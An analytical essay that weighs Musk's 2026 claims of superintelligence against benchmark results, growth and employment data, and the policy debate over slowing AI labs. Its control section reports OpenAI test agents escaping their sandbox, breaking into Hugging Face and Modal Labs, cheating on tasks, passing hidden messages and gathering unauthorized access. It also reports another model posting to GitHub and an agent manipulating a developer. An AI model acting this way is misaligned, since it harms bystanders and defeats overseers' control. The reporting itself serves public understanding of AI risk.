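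Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, presumably because more reasoning is little help once a model has misread the image. The exam deliberately targets weaknesses, so 86% is not an estimate of how reliable models are in everyday use. But the result does show that the same generation of AI can include a system able to refute a central hypothesis of computer science and systems that misread simple pictures.

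Models also differ greatly in how often they admit they don't know something. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

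These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate means it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, and a 4% rate means only one or two. Google's models guess so rarely that frequent guessing must be avoidable, and it probably depends on what developers reward in training. But OpenAI's strongest public model guessed more often than it declined, so greater ability alone doesn't remove the problem.

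The clearest gap is in controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialized systems do better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, though the trial covered only one narrow job. Musk's claim of superintelligence is about intellectual tasks, so clumsy robots do not count against it, but they do limit how quickly AI can change the physical world.

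### Superhuman at many things

Musk's summer remark that AI was "already superhuman at many things" was true, and by December it was true in a much stronger sense than being better than people at chess. Binder calls AI superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and the record supports him. The best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve many of these problems, so AI's success shows the strong kind of superhumanity that Vinge distinguished from mere speed. The Riemann proof is a less clear example because an expert guided the work.

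Musk's November claim that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" was false. A superintelligence would have to outperform the best people, but on nearly six in ten projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent's work was still not as good as a competent freelancer's. The top score roughly doubled between one generation of models and the next that autumn, and at that pace this could change within a year.

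## Did the economy and working life change at that pace?

AI could transform the economy without doing every job as well as a professional. Musk expects AI and robots to do so within a decade or two.

In November 2025, Musk told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, quotes him comparing it to growing vegetables in the backyard, which some people still do because they like it, even though they could buy them at the store. In July 2026, he told *The Economist* that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would no longer matter. He also expected falling prices, not rising ones, to become the main economic problem, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Fortune explains that if robots can build houses,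 grow food and provide health care at almost no cost, wages stop determining who gets what.

None of these forecasts has a 2026 deadline, but Musk has also predicted an economy ten times larger in ten years, which can be compared with current growth. The economy would have to grow about 26% a year (1.26^10 ≈ 10), doubling every three years.

| Growth per year | What grows at that rate | Size after ten years | Years to grow tenfold |
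|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | The economy in Musk's forecast | 10 times | 10 |
| 10% | China, roughly, in its three fastest decades | 2.6 times | 24 |
| 4.3% | US economy, third quarter of 2026 | 1.5 times | 55 |
| 2.1% | US output per hour worked, over the past year | 1.2 times | 111 |

The 4.3% comes from Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). It is an annual rate. The economy grew by about 1.1% in three months, which would add up to 4.3% over a year at the same pace. That is fast for a rich country, but the US had quarters at least as fast in 2014, long before ChatGPT.

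Output per hour is a better measure of progress toward the future Musk predicts than total output, because an economy can also grow by putting more people to work, and he expects fewer people to need to work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) shows the latest growth in output per hour at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to its average since the late 1940s.

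Growth could rise gradually instead of jumping to 26% at once. If it started at 4% and rose by five percentage points every year, it would reach 49% in the tenth year, and the economy would end up almost ten times as large. On that path, growth would already be 9% in the second year, so people could see whether Musk was right before the decade ended.

### What Nordhaus looked for

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist Nordhaus set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of 20% a year. By that definition, Musk is forecasting an economic singularity within ten years.

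Nordhaus asked why economic growth had not taken off even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. He argued that an economy needs more than information. People also need food and other goods, most of which still take labor, energy and materials to produce.

The effect on growth then depends on how easily computers can replace those other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper compared with labor. If firms respond by using more than 10% more computing per worker, the elasticity is above 1, and computing takes a growing share of their spending. If they use less than 10% more, the elasticity is below 1, and that share shrinks. In that case, even if computers improve forever, they eventually add almost nothing to growth, because nearly all spending goes to things that aren't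 improving.

The effect on growth follows from a standard formula, in which *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software:

growth of output = *a* × (growth in the amount of capital + growth in its efficiency) + (1 − *a*) × growth of labor

If the number of workers is constant and the two kinds of growth in capital add up to 12% a year, output grows by 4.8% a year when *a* is 0.4 and by 9.6% when *a* is 0.8. The extra output can pay for more machines, so capital also grows faster and the growth rate keeps rising. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and efficiency rising by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

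He turned this into six tests and applied them to US data. The last column below gives the verdicts from a newer version of the tests.

| What should happen | Nordhaus's result in 2017 | Stanford's verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Dropped, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
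| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could go either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Official statistics miss productivity gains | Negative | Dropped for now, too hard to measure |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. He extrapolated from the pace at which that share had been rising and calculated that it would reach 80% in about 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the version of the paper he published in 2021.

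### The tests in 2026

The update comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators. Three come from Nordhaus's list, some of them split into several measures, and the Lab added others such as interest rates and electricity. As of 1 July 2026, the Lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation, two as strong evidence, and none as evidence against one. It concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

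The neutral group includes the three that matter most for Musk's claim: growth in output, output per hour and total factor productivity. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labor and capital can't explain. If the economy were on its way to growing tenfold in ten years, the growth would eventually have to show up in that measure.

The two "strong" ratings are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the Lab used figures up to 2019 to simulate the values it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth as strong. An indicator that kept rising at its old pace can therefore score highly. The Lab says this happened with both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. It chose this method because it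 thinks a trend's persistence is itself evidence. That is reasonable for a transformation that has been building for decades, but it does little to show whether 2026 was special.

Still, six of the 12 indicators landed in the top fifth. If nothing had changed since 2010, only two or three should have landed there by luck. Several of them overlap, so this isn't as unlikely as it looks, but the economy does seem to be shifting toward computers and software.

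Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). If the full-year share is also below 50%, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929.

The other 50.4% is not all income from capital, since it also includes some taxes and what self-employed people earn. Even if it were, reaching 80% would take 63 years at the pace Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year. He also found that capital's share had been rising since 2000, and wrote that economists did not understand why. The record low therefore continues a trend that began before today's AI chatbots. AI may have added to it in 2026, but the figure alone can't show that.

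The boom in data centers is newer and much steeper. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (November 2026) reports that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. Axios attributes the upward revision of third-quarter growth partly to business investment, driven by the building of AI infrastructure.

But investment reflects what companies expect AI to be worth, not what it has produced so far. Construction adds to GDP when the builders do the work, whether or not the chips inside ever earn back their cost. Heavy investment in computers has also happened before without leading to a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that computers and similar equipment had only recently regained the share of business equipment they last held in the early 2000s, at the end of the internet boom. The share fell after that boom.

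### Fewer first jobs

If work is becoming optional, or AI is taking it over, there should be some sign of it in employment data. Three studies from 2026 looked for one in different countries.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%, so there was no mass displacement.

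By contrast, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its old level instead of 110%). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

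Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it shrinks once they account for education, and it is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes two popular alternative explanations less convincing. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

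The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

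That does not mean 75,000 jobs were lost, because fewer contracts also ended, and a firm that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill. Firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in how many people they employed.

Canada's figures fit an AI explanation less well. Statistics Canada used its labor force survey from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with hiring in the six months before August 2026. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the rates:

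| Jobs in Canada | Hiring rate, 2022 | Hiring rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI, ages 15 to 29 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| AI could replace much of the work, ages 15 to 29 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Hiring of young people fell more in jobs that AI barely affects. The drop in coding jobs looks like an effect of AI, but Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, points out that hiring there had climbed above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. Mehdi also mentions US tariffs and swings in immigration, either of which could hide an effect of AI as easily as mimic one.

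The Canadian result makes it more plausible that the American and French results have a shared cause other than AI, such as a weak market for beginners everywhere. It doesn't refute those results, because Statistics Canada measured hiring rates in a survey, while the American study measured how many people held jobs and could separate much narrower groups. None of the three countries shows a general loss of jobs to AI. At most, AI has visibly made a first office job harder to get. People who can't find one still need the pay, so this is not what Musk means by optional work.

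### Are the boasters rehiring?

Marcus goes further and argues that some employers are reversing their job cuts. He calls this the "Klarna Effect", after the Swedish payments company that advertised how much customer service its AI could handle and later resumed hiring people for that work. If AI matched people at ordinary work, employers would have no reason to rehire anyone.

Marcus relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report that described a push to expand head count as a reversal of what companies had been saying for much of the AI era. Some executives told the paper that they now needed more people because of AI's costs and limitations, and others wanted to rehire after layoffs. This is good evidence that some managers overestimated AI because, unlike most commentators, they had money at stake and had tried it in their own firms.

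The rehiring is weaker evidence about the whole economy. The *Journal* wrote of expanding "at least modestly" and gave economic uncertainty as another reason employers had held back, so part of the new hiring may have nothing to do with AI. We also can't tell from a few rehiring firms how many others kept their cuts. Cuts were still happening, too. CityNews mentions that Microsoft was offering voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees in late October, though that doesn't show AI was the reason.

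Rehiring can be a sign that AI works. If AI makes each programmer more productive, software gets cheaper, customers may order more of it, and the firm may need more programmers than before. An executive who rehires because AI costs too much may also cut those jobs again if the price falls. Rogelberg cites figures from the payments firm Ramp in which the price companies paid for a given amount of AI text fell by three quarters in about a year.

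Marcus also wrote in the summer, before models released in the autumn roughly doubled the top score on freelance work. His argument held for the AI that companies had used by then. It is a good reply to anyone who says AI has already replaced office workers, but it doesn't help much in predicting what firms will do with the models of 2027.

### Why the economy may lag behind

AI's mathematical results took months, but firms usually need years to get much out of a new technology because they have to reorganize around it. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came later, once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the factory floor.

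French firms seem to be at the first of these stages with AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, conducted from February to April. Two thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains, or about one in five of all firms surveyed. They expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years. Genre and Parpais think that reorganizing to make lasting use of AI is now harder than adopting it.

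Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab and co-wrote the study of young workers, calls the pattern a J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on training people and redesigning their work. The statistics record the cost but not what the firm has learned, so productivity seems to stall or dip before it climbs. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February he thought the climb had begun, because productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Later data have given his view little support. His own lab saw no break in the trend by July, and the 2.1% growth reported in November was lower than most readings of the previous two years.

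Amdahl's law applies to the economy as well as to research, so the work AI can't do limits how much AI can raise total output. Even if machines worked instantly and at no cost, they would have to do 90% of the work for output to rise tenfold.

Economists disagree about how strict this limit is. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. The model assumes that slow progress on tasks only people can do never holds back the rest. If it did, growth from AI would trail off. The disagreement is about how easily one kind of work can replace another. Nordhaus's first test looked at a similar question, and his result was ambiguous.

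Much of the remaining work is physical. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that robots are still expensive and highly specialized, and that after two centuries of building machines, each further improvement gets harder. She agrees with Musk that work is heading toward full automation but doubts his dates. Office work could change much sooner because customers don't need new machinery to automate it.

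Nordhaus considered the objection that AI will spread as slowly as steam and electricity did. He replied that those technologies multiplied human work, while a superintelligence would replace human intelligence. In his example, going from two pilots in a cockpit to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot. This suggests that growth could stay ordinary while people remain involved and then change abruptly. In 2026 most AI at work still had a person involved.

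Early growth figures can be misleading. Suppose an AI sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. The whole economy grows by 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 6% in the third, which would not look like a singularity. In the sixth year it grows by 24%, and after ten years it is 11 times its original size, slightly more than Musk predicted. If the sector instead slows to 2% growth after five years, the economy grows exactly as in the first case until then, but is only 1.6 times its original size after ten years.

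Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, but Nordhaus's argument is a reason to expect the second future. The first would require customers to want about a thousand times as much from the AI sector without its products losing their value to them.

The slow growth of 2026 therefore rules out a transformation that is already complete, because output per hour would not be rising at its usual postwar pace if machines did most of the work. Slow growth doesn't rule out a transformation that has just begun, but growth would look the same if none were coming, so it isn't evidence for Musk's claim either.

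### Abundance for whom?

Even an economy ten times larger would not by itself make work optional. In reply to the forecast for 2036, Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor who shares much of Musk's optimism, said money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg traces the reply to a 2024 essay in which Khosla warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else becomes less secure. Khosla's remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Musk has spoken of a "universal high income" but has not given details of how it would work.

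Nordhaus's simulation gives some support to the optimists. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but the economy grows so fast that wages are also rising by 200% a year by year 80. Workers' shrinking share of a huge economy can be worth far more than half of today's economy. But higher wages only help people who have a job. In Musk's future most people would not need one, so they would have to live on what they own or what a government gives them, and people would still have to decide how much that should be.

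## Is AI still under human control?

People can decide who gets the gains from AI only if they still control it. Vinge expected the Singularity to bring change "beyond any hope of control", and some people thought this had begun when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. But slowing the competition to build stronger AI systems is harder than stopping one system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

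OpenAI lowered the guardrails on several models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs.

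OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but some kept attacking for days on the assumption that the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

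The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company traced the attack to its own models. Because Hugging Face went public four days before OpenAI made that connection, it is hard to believe the people, mentioned by Quiroz-Gutierrez, who called the incident a marketing stunt.

### A drill or a warning shot?

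Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a list of events that included this attack. Brian Jackson, the research director who disagreed, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and he said neither had happened. Marcus argues that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, or a physical barrier between the test and the internet, would have prevented the attack. He doesn't think a system counts as uncontrollable if people have to leave out such protections first. He accepts that AI is poorly controlled, but says this is not new.

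OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before admitting to the attack, OpenAI had said it paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that an Anthropic agent had invented fake identities and tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. That test was also unusually permissive, and Axios knew of no resulting harm.

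OpenAI's findings, published a month after Jackson spoke, weaken his point about goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access that might help the group. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but continued anyway. Nobody had given the agents those aims, although the aims grew out of a test that people had set. The group was also far from acting as one, since its members often got in each other's way.

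Marcus is right that people could shut the models down, and OpenAI did. But people have to notice a problem before they can stop it, and OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not realize how serious this was. OpenAI therefore temporarily lost control of these agents. That is far from having systems nobody can stop, but Marcus's word "drill" is too mild for an exercise in which agents broke into a bystander's computers.

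The fact that safeguards were missing is also less reassuring than it sounds. Labs sometimes have to test a model with its safeguards lowered to find out how dangerous it is, so the same situation will come up again with stronger models. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including openly released ones, to reach similar ability soon. Once people have downloaded copies of a model, its maker can't switch them all off.

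Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had far more powerful models than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. "Many employees" is imprecise, but these people have seen models that outsiders like Marcus have not. However, their fears are about what might happen, and the companies were still able to keep the models unreleased.

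### Why one lab can't end the race

Axios compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In this invented example, Lab A and Lab B can each slow down or race. Each cell shows Lab A's score followed by Lab B's, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

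Lab A scores one point more by racing, whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down. Each lab fully controls its own decision, but neither can bring about the better result alone.

If the labs are frightened enough of what they are building, racing ahead alone might be worth only 2 points to them instead of 4. Each lab then does best by slowing down, provided the other does too. These labs mainly need a way to check on each other, whereas labs in a true prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for racing.

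In June Anthropic described its position in terms much like the second game. Quartz (2026) reports that the company saw little use in pausing alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. It wanted several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had. But a lab that secretly meant to keep racing could say the same thing without giving anything up.

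### From "if necessary" to "now"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories asked Washington to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, a smaller request than an actual slowdown. OpenAI supported this work but placed the need for it "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open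 Letter*.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that the labs now had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. Altman agreed with him on X the same day, and so did Musk, whose whole comment was "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'*. A few days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

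David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that night, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier." *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) covers his argument that the labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Each lab can do so on its own, and OpenAI had paused its own training after the July breach. But a lab that slows down alone may just lose its lead, and labs that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs had asked for, but that the AI-related bill due for a House vote that week was about power costs. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for safety.

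Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for the opposite reason. He doesn't trust the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules. It is still a poor reason to have no rules, and Karpf himself thinks an unregulated race leads to the worst outcomes.

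### A speed limit and a yardstick

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. To slow down AI that builds AI, it would also require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

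Such a wait would prevent a runaway series like Yudkowsky's, in which each generation of AI takes half as long as the last. With about three months added to each, generations of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months would take 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and none could take less than three. Progress could still be very fast, because the rule would limit how often new generations arrive, not how much better each one is. Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it is mainly useful as time to run checks.

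According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. The risk is real, since a rich lab can afford audits that a newcomer can't. But the speed limit would most restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it would be an unlikely way to protect a lead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

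Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown would not be enough without an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that deal. His conclusion depends on how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows. His point about China, however, applies to any purely American law.

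Also on 30 November, eight days after Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived, Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

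OpenAI suggested basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 does about as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely next words, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI found that such training had reinforced cheating in the model behind the July attack, so the limit could encourage the kind of training that may have contributed to it.

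### Which of these bind anyone?

The government's main step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord's name is not evidence of how capable AI has become. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Musk's SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

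In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argues that this ban would cover models already in use.

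| Measure | Date (2026) | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter by lab employees | 28 July | Nobody |
| Amodei's call to slow down | 12 September | Nobody |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | September | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| White House accord | 29 September | Nobody by law; six companies have promised to meet the first deadline |
| Amodei's proposed law | 30 November | Nobody yet; Anthropic follows its own 14-day version |
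| Altman and Brockman's limits | 30 November | Nobody |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes a law more likely. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

At the end of 2026, nobody controlled the race as a whole. That doesn't meet the Singularity test either, because disagreement among people, rather than the machines, is preventing a slowdown. Countries in an arms race have the same problem, and some have solved it with treaties and inspections.

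### Can Musk back a slowdown he called pointless?

Musk's support in September seems to contradict what he said on Moonshots in December 2025. In The Singju Post's transcript, Blundin and Diamandis call a deliberate slowdown impossible. Musk says he used to recommend one but that it was "pointless", and that he concluded, "I can either be a spectator or a participant, but I can't stop it." By taking part, he could at least try to steer AI in a good direction. Diamandis makes the broader claim that "There's no on-off switch".

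Musk was talking about what he could do himself, and several leading labs might be able to slow a race that one person can't stop. Amodei also believes pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he still wants it to go more slowly. Musk's two statements are therefore compatible if he came to think the other labs might slow down. He gave no reasons in his three-word post, so this is only a guess.

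Musk's view of government is harder to reconcile with his support. In the same interview, he said AI was moving at least ten times faster than government, and that the one thing government could do was issue people money. Amodei's September essay, however, included a plan for regulation. Musk may have agreed with the essay's goal but not its plan.

Musk had also argued for speed a few weeks before the post. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report by The Information that Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. Landymore asks why it matters who is first if everyone loses control anyway. One possible answer is that whoever builds such an AI could influence its values before control is lost. On Moonshots,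 Musk said that an AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty will care about people. But this is an argument for building it first, which gives a company a strong reason to leave slowing down to its competitors.

In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was no chance of a slowdown, because "Elon Musk would never slow down." Musk has since voiced support for a slowdown but has not yet acted on it. His company was behind its rivals in coding in March, so a slower race could help it catch up, and his support will require little of him until he has to hold back a model of his own.
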